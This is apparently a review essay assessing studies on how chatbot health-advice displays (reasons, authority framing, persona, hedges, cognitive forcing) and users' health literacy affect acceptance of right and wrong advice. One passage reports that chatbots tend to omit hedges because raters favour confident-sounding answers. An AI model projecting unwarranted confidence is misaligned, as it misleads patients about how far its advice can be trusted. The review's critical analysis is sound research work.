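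The displayed text was a sentence or two about the chatbot's values, written by GPT-4o, and contained no reasoning about the problem. The researchers used a separate prompt, identical for all groups, to produce the advice. One participant, who felt guilty about spending too little time with their parents, was told that the chatbot would draw on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The advice was to set aside time each week for calls or visits, but nothing in the procedure ensured that it was based on any study. Another participant took the displayed text as confirmation that the chatbot's information "was based on what it considered reliable sources".

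Showing the chatbot's thinking raised ratings even though the thinking contained no evidence for the answer. Some of the effect may have come from the wait, because only the groups that saw thinking waited the extra five seconds, and one person liked that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". Chen and colleagues used a spinner in their hiring experiment to guard against this.

### Reasons for advice that people don't want

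More trust can be useful when people would otherwise reject good advice. In India, doctors often prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, and patients have come to expect them. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) studies how people there respond to a chatbot that follows medical guidelines instead.

In one study, 200 adults at a large institution in Bangalore, from kitchen staff to researchers, compared two chatbots' conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots diagnosed each condition correctly. One gave the recommended treatment, while the other overprescribed, offering antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

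For the first 100 people, the correct chatbot gave no reason for avoiding the more popular treatment, and 54% preferred the overprescribing chatbot in at least two of the three cases. The abstract describes this as a majority rejecting the guidelines, but it could easily be chance. For the other 100 people, the correct chatbot added a short reason. In the cold case, it said that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. In the toddler case, it acknowledged that the drug can stop diarrhoea quickly but said doctors don't recommend it below the age of two. In this group, 85% preferred the correct chatbot, compared with 46% of the first group, and the difference appeared among both more and less educated people.

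A rise of 39 percentage points is large, even though the two groups were recruited separately. The reasons were well chosen because each addressed the treatment people expected. Several participants had said rest was not a treatment, and one asked why they should take time off work for a doctor to tell them to rest. A general explanation of how colds develop might not have resolved that objection.

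However, the overprescribing chatbot never gave a reason. It could have claimed that antibiotics prevent a cold from turning into something worse, and some participants already believed that antibiotics strengthen the immune system. If a bad reason had persuaded people just as easily, the experiment would have shown that reasons are persuasive, but not that they help people recognize good advice. One participant said that an explanation let them work out whether a treatment was wrong, while another asked, "How can we judge a doctor's advice?"

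### A chatbot that speaks for the health department

In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) asked 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan whether they would follow advice shown in chatbot mock-ups. These workers, known as ASHAs, support mothers and newborns and have some official training. The mock-ups presented the same advice, half of it wrong, in four ways: as plain information, as what most local ASHAs do, as the experience of a fellow ASHA, or as a health department guideline.

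The table combines their answers to routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and harder ones, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth. The counts are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Presented as | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 | 0.88 | −0.55 |
| What most ASHAs do | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 | 0.32 | −0.66 |
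| A fellow ASHA's experience | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 | −0.53 | −1.33 |
| A health department guideline | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 | 2.67 | 0.07 |

Workers accepted nearly all the advice from a fellow ASHA, right or wrong. When the chatbot cited the health department, they accepted about as much of the right advice but hardly any of the wrong advice. The gap between 18 of 33 and 2 of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few decisions. The workers disliked the official voice, though. It won 11 of 61 side-by-side comparisons, while the fellow ASHA's won 53.

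Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the formal tone slowed people down and made them compare the advice with what they knew, and one worker described doing this. Another possible reason is that the official voice turned the advice into a claim the workers could check. They had learned the health department's guidelines, so when a chatbot attributed bad advice to the department, they could recognize the attribution as false. But a story about a colleague who stopped trying to persuade a family could be true even if she was wrong to stop.

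If so, the result probably won't hold for patients. Someone who doesn't know the guidelines can't notice that a chatbot has misquoted them, and the department's name might make the wrong advice more convincing. A study with patients would also need to test citing an authority separately from using an official tone, because this study combined the two.

The results are less reliable than the size of the effect suggests. Each worker made only four decisions, and the questions weren't perfectly balanced across the four voices. The paper also reports identical regression coefficients for the routine and harder questions, although the acceptance rates differed. The coefficients match the rates for the routine questions, so those reported for the harder questions are presumably a copying mistake.

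### What people say they would do and what they do

These six experiments differ in how close they came to measuring what people do about their health:

| Study | Closest measure to health behaviour |
|---|---|
| Woodcock and colleagues | Whether someone in a video should follow the advice |
| Wang and colleagues | Willingness to use ChatGPT in future |
| Shi and colleagues | Attitude to seeking help from friends and family |
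| Cox and colleagues | Comments on willingness to follow the advice |
| Raghunath and colleagues | Which chatbot's advice they would accept |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Whether they would follow the advice |

All of these measures capture opinions, attitudes, intentions or stated choices. Wadhwa and colleagues call their measure behavioural because it is a yes-or-no decision rather than a trust rating, but no participant vaccinated a child or visited a family as a result. None of the six teams varied an explanation and then recorded whether people sought care or took a medicine.

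A larger randomized trial also measured only decisions about invented patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they would normally use at home. Everyone had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5% and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. On both measures, they did no better than people without the chatbots.

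The trial compared models but not displays, and the best models are now much better than the ones it tested. It still shows that people can make poor decisions even when they use a capable model. Some participants, for example, left out details that the chatbot needed. A display that listed the missing details might help.

The evidence on what people do with health answers comes from surveys, which rely on people's memory and honesty. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people in May 2024, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these chatbot users, 48.4% reported following its advice and 19.4% checking it against another source. For search engines, the figures were 63.2% and 49.5%.

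Yun and Bickmore describe people as more cautious with chatbots, which fits the lower rate of following advice but not the lower rate of checking information. About 29% of chatbot users must have followed advice without reporting any check, even if everyone who checked also followed the advice. We can't tell whether that was unwise, because the survey didn't establish which advice was right. People also used chatbots relatively often for diet and fitness, where a mistake usually matters less than with medicines. The survey included only 63 chatbot users, so the true share who followed the advice could be from about 36% to 61%.

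People who described how they had checked a chatbot's information mostly named web searches and established health websites. None mentioned asking a health professional, although that was the most common way people checked information from search engines. This could be because they had asked the chatbots about less serious matters, or because they didn't want to tell a doctor that they had used a chatbot.

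*Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ding and Wang, 2026) provides some support for the second possibility. Ding and Wang interviewed 48 people in China who had used AI to interpret their symptoms. Many hid this from their doctors for fear of seeming distrustful. Interviewees typically turned to AI late at night, or when symptoms were worrying but didn't seem to justify a hospital visit. Some said its explanations had stopped them from imagining the worst. Others had meant to ignore a symptom but sought treatment because AI advised it.

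One patient with inflamed gums learned from AI that rinsing the area might help. When a dentist proposed removing the tooth, the patient asked about rinsing, and the dentist agreed to try it. The explanation changed the treatment, though the patient never learned whether removal would have been better. In another case, AI suggested that shingles might be causing a patient's radiating pain, but the first doctor recommended a breast examination because there was no rash. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and the patient lost some trust in the first doctor.

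Ding and Wang also surveyed 546 people. Those who rated AI's explanations highly reported judging their symptoms more sensibly (correlation 0.55), taking a more active part in consultations (0.61) and trusting physicians more (0.49). The paper calls the first of these "calibrated illness appraisal", but the survey only asked people whether AI had helped them judge their symptoms reasonably. Their judgements weren't compared with a diagnosis, so someone a chatbot had wrongly reassured could score highly. People who tend to agree with survey statements would also produce correlations like these, and Ding and Wang didn't adjust for age, education or health.

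The choice of respondents also makes the results look more favourable. The survey included only people who had seen a health professional in the previous six months, so it excluded anyone who had stayed away from doctors during that time because a chatbot told them not to worry. That group is most at risk from convincing but wrong reassurance.

Researchers can include such people by recruiting them before they decide whether to seek care and then following them. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients in China for four weeks as they used chatbots around real medical visits, but this is only a partial solution because it chose people who already expected several appointments. A trial could recruit people when they first ask a chatbot about a symptom, randomly vary whether they see reasons or sources, and check appointment and pharmacy records a few weeks later. Doctors would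 also need to assess each case, because someone with temporal arteritis needs the extra appointment and someone with a tension headache does not.

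## Do people with lower health literacy respond differently?

An experiment that reports one average for everybody can miss that a display helps some people and misleads others. In the skin study, doctors and lay people reacted differently to the same explanations, but lay people also differ a great deal among themselves, and many can't work out a dosing schedule from a leaflet. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) cites a survey of eight European Union countries in which 47% of people had inadequate health literacy.

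### Deference, indifference or caution

People with low health literacy could plausibly react to technical-sounding reasons in three ways. They may defer to the chatbot because its reasons sound like a doctor's, even though they can't judge them. They may find the reasons no help and decide as they would have without them, while more literate readers use the same text to catch mistakes. Or they may become more cautious because the text is hard to follow. Degachi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with lower health literacy trusted specialists and medical websites less than others did, and trusted blogs and social media more, so a scientific tone may not impress them.

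| Reaction to technical reasons | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Change in d′ and c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | More | More | c falls |
| Indifference | About the same | About the same | Neither changes, though d′ may rise among more literate readers |
| Caution | Fewer | Fewer | c rises |

A trust questionnaire can't distinguish these reactions, because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The reactions can also cancel out in the average, so if half of the readers defer to the chatbot and the other half trust it less, the explanation will seem to have had no effect.

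A survey of 487 adults who had used AI for health information gives some support to the idea that people with lower health literacy defer to AI. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, reports that survey respondents with higher eHealth literacy had a stronger intention to verify what the AI told them. Those who found the information mentally demanding were more inclined to follow it without verifying it. However, these are correlations between self-reports, and hard-to-follow text could still make some readers stop and question it.

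### A scientific chatbot and a friendly one

Degachi and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing these predictions. They showed 57 people in the European Union and Britain a scripted chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One of the chatbot's three answers contained a factual mistake. Each answer came with two links to accurate pages, one made to look like a scientific journal and the other like a popular article.

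About half of the participants saw a scientific chatbot, which quoted statistics and described filtered coffee as "less atherogenic". The rest saw a friendly one, which used emojis and jokes and said filtered coffee was less likely to "mess up your cholesterol levels". Both versions gave the same facts. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, one for each of the chatbot's answers, and earned a small bonus for each question they got right.

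The researchers measured health literacy with a 16-item version of the European Health Literacy Survey, a self-report scale. They classed 22 people as high, 18 as middle and 17 as low. They had predicted that the scientific style would persuade people and discourage them from checking the sources, and that this effect would be strongest in people with low literacy.

Two-thirds of the participants (38 of 57) clicked no links. Low-literacy participants who saw the scientific chatbot clicked more often than those who saw the friendly one, the opposite of the prediction. High-literacy participants clicked more often if they saw the friendly chatbot. The low-literacy group's ratings of how risky it would be to rely on the chatbot, on a scale from 3 to 15, also went against the prediction. The group sizes in the table are calculated from the reported averages.

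| Health literacy | Perceived risk, friendly chatbot | Perceived risk, scientific chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7.80 (10 people) | 7.00 (12 people) |
| Middle | 9.17 (12 people) | 7.67 (6 people) |
| Low | 8.14 (7 people) | 9.10 (10 people) |

This looks like caution. Some participants wrote that they found the scientific chatbot difficult to understand, and Degachi and colleagues suggest that this may have led people with low literacy to consult the sources.

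Neither participants' agreement with the chatbot nor their accuracy on the three questions differed significantly by chatbot style or health literacy. But each participant saw only one wrong answer, so the low-literacy group had just 17 chances to accept one, 7 with the friendly chatbot and 10 with the scientific one. A large difference could easily have gone undetected.

Agreement was also a rough measure of reliance. One participant accepted the chatbot's wrong figure of 600 mg of caffeine but decided that 500 mg was close enough to be risky, and so answered correctly. Their answer looked like independent judgement even though the chatbot had misled them.

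The two chatbots in the experiment differed in vocabulary, humour and tone. Both offered links, and neither displayed its reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of displaying it.

### Coefficients larger than the scale

Even the findings on clicks and risk are shaky. Degachi and colleagues analysed the number of times people opened a source page using Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of an expected count. The coefficient for the scientific style is −71.2. Taken alone, it means that switching from the friendly chatbot to the scientific one multiplies the expected number of visits by e^−71.2, or about 10^−31, which is an implausibly large drop.

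This is implausible, and the model doesn't quite imply it, because other large terms have the opposite sign, including +82.0 for people with low literacy who saw the scientific chatbot and +85.6 for people with middle literacy who saw it. The −71.2 applies to a highly literate person who scores zero on both acceptance and fear of AI, and the sample may not have included anyone like that.

The model for perceived risk has the same problem. Its coefficient for the combination of low literacy and scientific style is −25.8, on a scale only 12 points wide, and the sign is negative even though people with low literacy reported more risk with the scientific chatbot. The averages in the table are a safer guide than these coefficients.

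Coefficients like these are typical of a model with too many terms for its data. This one has 17 terms and an intercept, estimated from 57 people. In effect, it fits a starting level and two slopes, for acceptance and fear of AI, to each of the six groups in the table, and the smallest group has six people. When most people in a group that small have a count of zero, the model can keep improving its fit to the zeros by making its coefficients more extreme.

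Four participants also account for at least 84 of the roughly 203 visits to source pages, with more than 20 visits each. Ordinary Poisson regression assumes that the variance of the counts is about equal to their mean after accounting for the other variables. Here the variance is about 16 times the mean. The other variables may explain some of the excess, but probably not all of it, in which case p-values such as the 0.007 for chatbot style are too small.

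A simpler calculation gives a better idea of the uncertainty. People with low health literacy rated the scientific chatbot 0.96 points riskier than the friendly one, with a rough 95% interval from −1 to 3, so the true difference could be large, zero or slightly in the other direction.

Degachi and colleagues propose that a chatbot could speak warmly to people with low literacy when it is confident and switch to a cold, scientific style when it isn't, to encourage them to check its answers. Evidence from 17 people is weak support for this design. It would also make answers hardest to understand when they are most likely to be wrong.

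### A doctor's title and a doctor's vocabulary

Larger experiments on a different cue suggest that people with lower health literacy defer more to a chatbot. *Bridging the health literacy gap through AI chatbot design* (2025) reports two experiments, in which 327 and 241 people had a medical consultation with a chatbot presented as a plain bot, a male doctor or a female doctor. Both doctors raised cognitive trust, which usually means confidence in someone's competence, and the female doctor also raised emotional trust. These effects were significant among people who rated their own health literacy as low but not among those who rated it as high. People who trusted the chatbot more also intended to use it more.

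The paper presents this as a way to narrow the health literacy gap. It would help if people with low literacy were missing out on good advice because they distrusted chatbots. But putting a doctor's name on a chatbot does not add to its knowledge, and the study measured trust and intentions, not whether people could tell sound advice from unsound. The same cue could make wrong advice more convincing to the people least able to check it.

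A title is also much easier to take in than an argument. The findings on doctors and those of Degachi and colleagues could both be right if people with low literacy respond well to a simple sign of expertise but are put off by expert language they can't follow. No experiment seems to have tested the two together in this group.

In *The Effects of a Health Care Chatbot's Complexity and Persona*, Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023) varied a chatbot's language and persona, but their participants were 71 university students. The students had up to 15 minutes to ask the chatbot about blood pressure. A researcher in another room secretly supplied its prepared answers, written in either technical language (twelfth-grade reading level or above) or plain language (eighth grade or below). The chatbot was named Dr Sarah, Nurse Sarah or Nursing Student Sarah.

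Neither the title nor the language had a significant effect on trust. Students who got technical answers learned more. Their odds of improving by at least four questions on a knowledge test were 2.7 times those of students who got plain answers, though the interval runs from 1.05 to 7.4. Biro and colleagues suggest that simplification did not help because the students already had fairly high health literacy, and that plain language might work better for other people. The test drew on health textbooks and websites, so its wording may also have been closer to that of the technical answers.

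In one of the few chatbot studies to measure health literacy with a performance test, students who scored higher were more likely to trust the chatbot. Each extra point was associated with double the odds of trusting it (odds ratio interval 1.1 to 4.0). But only 9 of the 71 students reported not trusting it, so the result depends on a few people. An intensive care nurse had checked the chatbot's answers, so the more literate students had good reason to trust it. The experiment can't show whether they would have been quicker than other students to distrust a chatbot that was wrong.

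### Do more literate people trust AI more?

*Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI* (Sönmez, 2026) found a relationship in the same direction in a much larger sample. In this survey, 354 adults in Istanbul rated their own health literacy and their attitudes to AI in medicine. The correlation between the two was 0.51 and hardly weakened after adjustment for age, gender and education. Health literacy correlated somewhat less with trust in the information AI provides than with AI's perceived benefits.

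The correlation doesn't show that health literacy makes people favour AI. Generally confident people may rate themselves highly at handling health information and also feel comfortable with new technology. A habit of giving high ratings could also link the two scores, as it could in Ding and Wang's survey. Sönmez recruited people in public places in three districts, and 42.5% of them were under 25.

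Sönmez also infers that health-literate people interpret AI's health information more effectively and recognize when they need a doctor. The survey didn't show respondents any AI advice, so it supports only the much weaker claim that health-literate people like the idea of medical AI more.

A study can only show whether people with higher health literacy judge advice better if some of the advice is bad. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) gave 115 people 15 short chatbot exchanges about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. The researchers classified the advice as accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five, but no clinician checked this. Participants agreed that the advice was accurate in 75% of the accurate cases and 23% of the inaccurate ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.4, far higher than in most of the experiments on reasoning and sources, perhaps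 because the researchers had asked an AI to write deliberately wrong advice and some of it was easy to spot.

Self-rated health literacy had no significant association with trust in the advice, but this doesn't rule out an effect. Literacy was measured with a single question, and only six people rated theirs as low. The analysis also tested whether people with higher health literacy trusted the advice more on average. If they trusted accurate advice more and inaccurate advice less, the two differences could cancel out, and the analysis would miss even a large benefit.

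### Warnings about AI and a quiz of two questions

The largest experiment on how users' knowledge changes their reactions measured AI literacy instead. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, registered their predictions in advance and recruited 500 American adults:

1. Participants answered two quiz questions about language models.
2. Of the 500, 384 read a series of cards about the risks of AI, each with an example of a bad health answer. One example assumed that a person planning a family with a partner must have a husband.
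3. For about half of these people, the cards covered risks specific to health, and for the rest, risks of language models in general. Some people in each half also read cards on why the risks arise, for instance because models generate text from probabilities.
4. The remaining 116 people skipped the cards and saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes.
5. Everyone read the same five chatbot conversations, on topics from prediabetes to loneliness, and then rated their trust in chatbots for health information and their confidence in deciding when to use them.

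| Comparison | Effect on trust, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Effect on confidence in deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cards or only the usual notice | −0.45 (−0.66 to −0.24) | −0.14 (−0.35 to 0.07) |
| Health risks or general risks | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.05) | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| With or without an account of how models work | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.14) |

The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5. They also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Many participants wrote that they would now be careful and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

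The explanation of how language models work had no significant effect on trust (p = 0.071). It may still have affected trust, since the estimate is almost as large as the significant effect of making the risks specific to health. This explanation is quite different from a reasoning trace because it describes language models in general and gives readers nothing to check in a particular answer.

The cards lowered trust most among people with the lowest AI literacy, as measured by the quiz. Among those who saw only the usual notice, the lowest scorers trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. If the reported coefficients are in points on the five-point scale, the cards lowered trust by roughly 0.7 points among people who got both questions wrong and 0.1 among those who got both right. Confidence fell by about 0.6 points in the first group and rose by about 0.3 in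 the second.

The cards also lowered confidence more among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. But Zhou and colleagues tested ten such interactions, and only the one between AI literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

They describe the cards as a corrective for overtrust. But lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted chatbots too much, and participants never had to tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who now avoids chatbots would count as corrected, even if they turn to a worse source.

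### Why AI literacy can't stand in for health literacy

These results don't necessarily predict how people with low health literacy would respond, because someone can understand AI well and still struggle with health information. A programmer, for example, may know how a language model picks its next word but not notice that a cold remedy contains ibuprofen.

AI literacy and health literacy may even be related to trust in opposite ways. Among people who had seen only the usual notice, those with higher AI literacy trusted chatbots less, whereas in the studies by Biro and colleagues and by Sönmez, people with higher health literacy trusted AI or its information more. A researcher who used one as a substitute for the other could get the direction of the effect wrong.

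The link between low quiz scores and high trust is partly built into the quiz. One of its two questions was about what a language model does. The other was about how to treat information from one, and the correct answer was that it isn't necessarily more trustworthy than internet sources and needs cross-checking. People who trust chatbots a lot will tend to get this second question wrong.

*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* found that the more explainable people considered an AI system, the better they reported understanding it, and that this association was much stronger at high AI literacy (0.54) than at low (0.16). This fits the idea that people need some background to benefit from an explanation, but it doesn't show which background matters when the explanation is about medicines. The results by familiarity in Palod and colleagues' exam experiment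 don't show this either, because knowing the answer to a chemistry problem is closer to topic knowledge than to health literacy.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to vary whether a chatbot shows its reasoning and also measure participants' health literacy. The closest experiments vary tone, titles or warnings. An exploratory analysis in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, a randomized trial with surgical patients, suggests that structured information about AI reduced anxiety more among people with lower eHealth literacy. However, lower anxiety doesn't necessarily make patients better at judging answers.

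An experiment that could tell deference, indifference and caution apart might look like this:

- **Displays.** One group sees only the answer, another sees it with reasons in plain language, and a third sees it with the same reasons in technical language. All three wait equally long.
- **Answers.** Half of the answers are wrong. Some wrong answers reassure people who should see a doctor, and others alarm people who needn't. Every wrong answer contradicts a medicine leaflet that participants can open.
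- **Literacy.** Everyone takes a performance test, such as the Newest Vital Sign with its ice cream label, before the researchers assign them to a display. The researchers also measure AI literacy, education and knowledge of the topic.
- **Behaviour.** Participants choose a product from a mock pharmacy shelf and decide how much an invented patient should take. They can open the leaflet first, or give up part of their bonus to ask a pharmacist. The researchers record all of these choices.

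The reasons come in two versions so that researchers can randomly vary how much literacy the text demands. They can't assign health literacy itself at random, so if people with low scores accept more wrong answers when they see reasons, the cause could be their literacy or something that goes with it, such as less schooling or poorer eyesight. If plain wording removes the difference between low and high scorers, difficulty with the text is a likely cause.

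Researchers can test wrong advice only with invented patients, because giving it to someone who might act on it would be unethical. A follow-up with real patients would have to use answers that doctors had approved. It could show whether reasons lead people with low health literacy to follow good advice, but not whether reasons protect them from bad advice.

### Why it would have to be large

Testing whether a display works differently in two groups takes many more people than testing whether it works at all. Suppose N people are split evenly between two displays, and individual scores have a standard deviation of σ. Each average comes from N/2 people, so the variance of the difference between the displays is

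σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

To compare the display's effect in people with low and high literacy, researchers have to subtract one difference from another. This involves four averages, each from only N/4 people:

4 × σ²/(N/4) = 16σ²/N

Detecting a gap between the literacy groups takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, because the estimate of the gap has four times the variance. The gap is also often smaller than the average effect. If a display raises trust by 0.625 standard deviations in one group and 0.375 in the other, the average effect is 0.5 and the gap is 0.25. Because this gap is half the size of the average effect, the required sample quadruples again, to 16 times as many people.

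Zhou and colleagues calculated that they needed about 90 people per condition for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The exam experiment would have needed about 80 people per display for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 in d′. The table adapts these figures to a study with two displays and two equally large literacy groups.

| What the study should detect | Trust, 0.5 standard deviations | d′, 0.41 |
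|---|---|---|
| Average effect of the display | 180 people | 160 people |
| A gap between literacy groups as large as that effect | 720 people | 640 people |
| A gap half as large | 2,880 people | 2,560 people |

A third display would increase the number of people needed by half. Giving each person more answers to judge would make d′ more precise, but only up to a point, because people also differ from one another. By the same arithmetic, a study of 57 people split evenly into two literacy groups would reliably detect a gap only if it were about 1.5 standard deviations or larger. Few of the displays covered so far changed any outcome by even half a standard deviation.

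These totals are also based on half of the participants having low literacy, which won't happen by itself on an online panel. In Denecke and Gabarron's sample, about 5% rated their literacy as low. With that split, the study would need about 3,600 people instead of the 720 in the table. Deliberately recruiting people with low literacy through clinics, pharmacies and adult education classes, and reading the questions aloud to those who need it, would be far cheaper.

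## Which displays help people reject wrong answers?

A display can reduce the number of wrong answers people accept by making them less willing to accept any answer from the chatbot. To be useful, it has to lower acceptance of wrong answers by more than it lowers acceptance of right ones. In the Theta experiment, people shown links to real pages accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Most designs meant to curb overreliance reduce acceptance of both, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the chatbot is right and how serious its mistakes are.

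Suppose again that a share p of the answers is right and that accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one. A design that lowers both H and F then does more good than harm if

k > p / (1 − p) × (fall in H / fall in F)

For a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, p / (1 − p) is 19. If a design lowers H and F by the same number of points, it is worth using only where accepting a wrong answer is more than 19 times as bad as rejecting a right one. If it lowers H by half as many points as F, the threshold drops to 9.5 times.

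### A chatbot that admits doubt

The simplest design is a few words of doubt at the start of an answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 American adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Some worked without AI. The rest saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In one group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, half began with an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A third group saw no hedges. Everyone could also search the web.

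People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw no hedges. People who saw impersonal hedges answered 67.9% correctly, which was not significantly higher than the group without hedges. The table splits these results by whether the AI was right. The percentages are a statistical model's estimates, not raw shares, and the split was exploratory.

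| Answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |

The impersonal hedge lowered acceptance of the answers it was attached to by 15 points when they were wrong and 12 points when they were right. The first-person hedge lowered acceptance by 8 points for wrong answers and 3 points for right ones. The first-person group did better overall because its members also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge.

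People's explanations for the hedges suggest why. When asked why the AI's answers were hedged, 21% of people shown first-person hedges blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those shown impersonal hedges. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People who blame the AI's limitations have reason to doubt all its answers, rather than only its answer to a hard question. This could also explain why first-person hedges lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, while impersonal hedges did not lower it.

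With either hedge, the AI's wrong answers still made people less accurate. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw a hedged answer were right about 50% of the time, compared with 65% for people without AI.

### When the doubt is in the wrong place

Kim, Liao and colleagues added hedges at random, so they were unrelated to whether the answer was right. Hedging only wrong answers should work better. If people reacted to each hedge as they did in the experiment, impersonal hedges on wrong answers alone would give a d′ (a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) of 1.58. Putting them on right answers alone would give 0.51, because they would make people doubt right answers instead of wrong ones. For first-person hedges, the figures would be 1.47 and 1.08, so misplaced impersonal hedges would do more damage.

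Chatbots are more likely to leave out a hedge than to add a needless one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this partly to training, since human raters often prefer answers that sound confident, whether or not they are correct. In the medical experiment, a missing hedge left people no worse off than if the AI had never hedged. But the experiment was a single short session, and the hedges were placed at random. If a chatbot's hedges were usually well placed, people might become less careful with answers that had none, and its confident mistakes could be harder to catch. One participant already assumed that the AI was mostly correct when it seemed confident.

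Expressing doubt in an answer might also prompt people to check its sources. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, showed six people quiz answers with a citation that was either relevant or unrelated. They opened the citation for 70% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. The paper also concludes that the hedge lowered acceptance mainly when the citation was unrelated. Accepted answers fell from 36 to 30 out of 60 with unrelated citations and from 38 to 34 with relevant ones, a difference of only two judgements. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, but the paper doesn't report how many of the wrong answers people accepted.

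Marking uncertainty does not always help people reject wrong answers. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people opened fewer links and searched the web less when the display marked how certain the AI was about each relation it stated. When it marked individual words, people agreed with the AI more often but became no better at detecting errors. Detailed markings may give readers the impression that someone has already checked the answer, whereas a plain "I'm not sure" leaves the checking to them.

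### Arguments for and against

A display can also present the case against an answer along with the case for it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this early on, with GPT-3.5, in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowdworkers, 16 for each of five displays, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be misleading. One display showed ChatGPT's verdict, which was right 78% of the time, with a one-sided explanation. Another showed ChatGPT's arguments for both sides and no overall verdict.

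In the table, H is the share of judgements that matched ChatGPT's one-sided verdict when that verdict was right, and F is the share that matched it when it was wrong. The same definitions apply to people who never saw the verdict.

| Display | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 44% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 |
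| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 |

Seeing arguments for both sides stopped people from accepting many wrong answers, but didn't make them better at telling when ChatGPT was right. With no verdict to copy, they agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. If ChatGPT were right 95% of the time, the 21-point fall in how often people accepted wrong answers would justify the 14-point fall in how often they accepted right ones only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 13 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The figure for the two-sided explanation in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues was similar, at about 11 times.

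Some of the benefit may have come from ChatGPT sometimes failing to argue for the wrong side even when the researchers told it to, which revealed the right answer. When people explained their judgements, 42% of the reasons were about which argument was stronger, and 27% were that both sides had reached the same conclusion. A newer model would probably make a competent case for either side, so readers would lose this clue.

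The Wikipedia passages lowered F nearly as much as the two-sided arguments and reduced correct judgements by less, though with 16 people per display that difference could be chance. But people took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the one-sided explanation.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means interrupting people before they can accept an answer automatically. The best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), analysed the choices of 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was wrong about the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first.

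When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. The three designs that delayed the suggestion lowered this to 48%. Overall, both groups found the right ingredient about equally often (56% and 57%), which implies that the delays did some harm when the AI was right. The reported averages imply that people in those cases were right about 72% of the time with an immediate suggestion and about 67% with a delayed one. Delaying the suggestion is still one of the better tradeoffs, with a k of about 6 at 95% accuracy.

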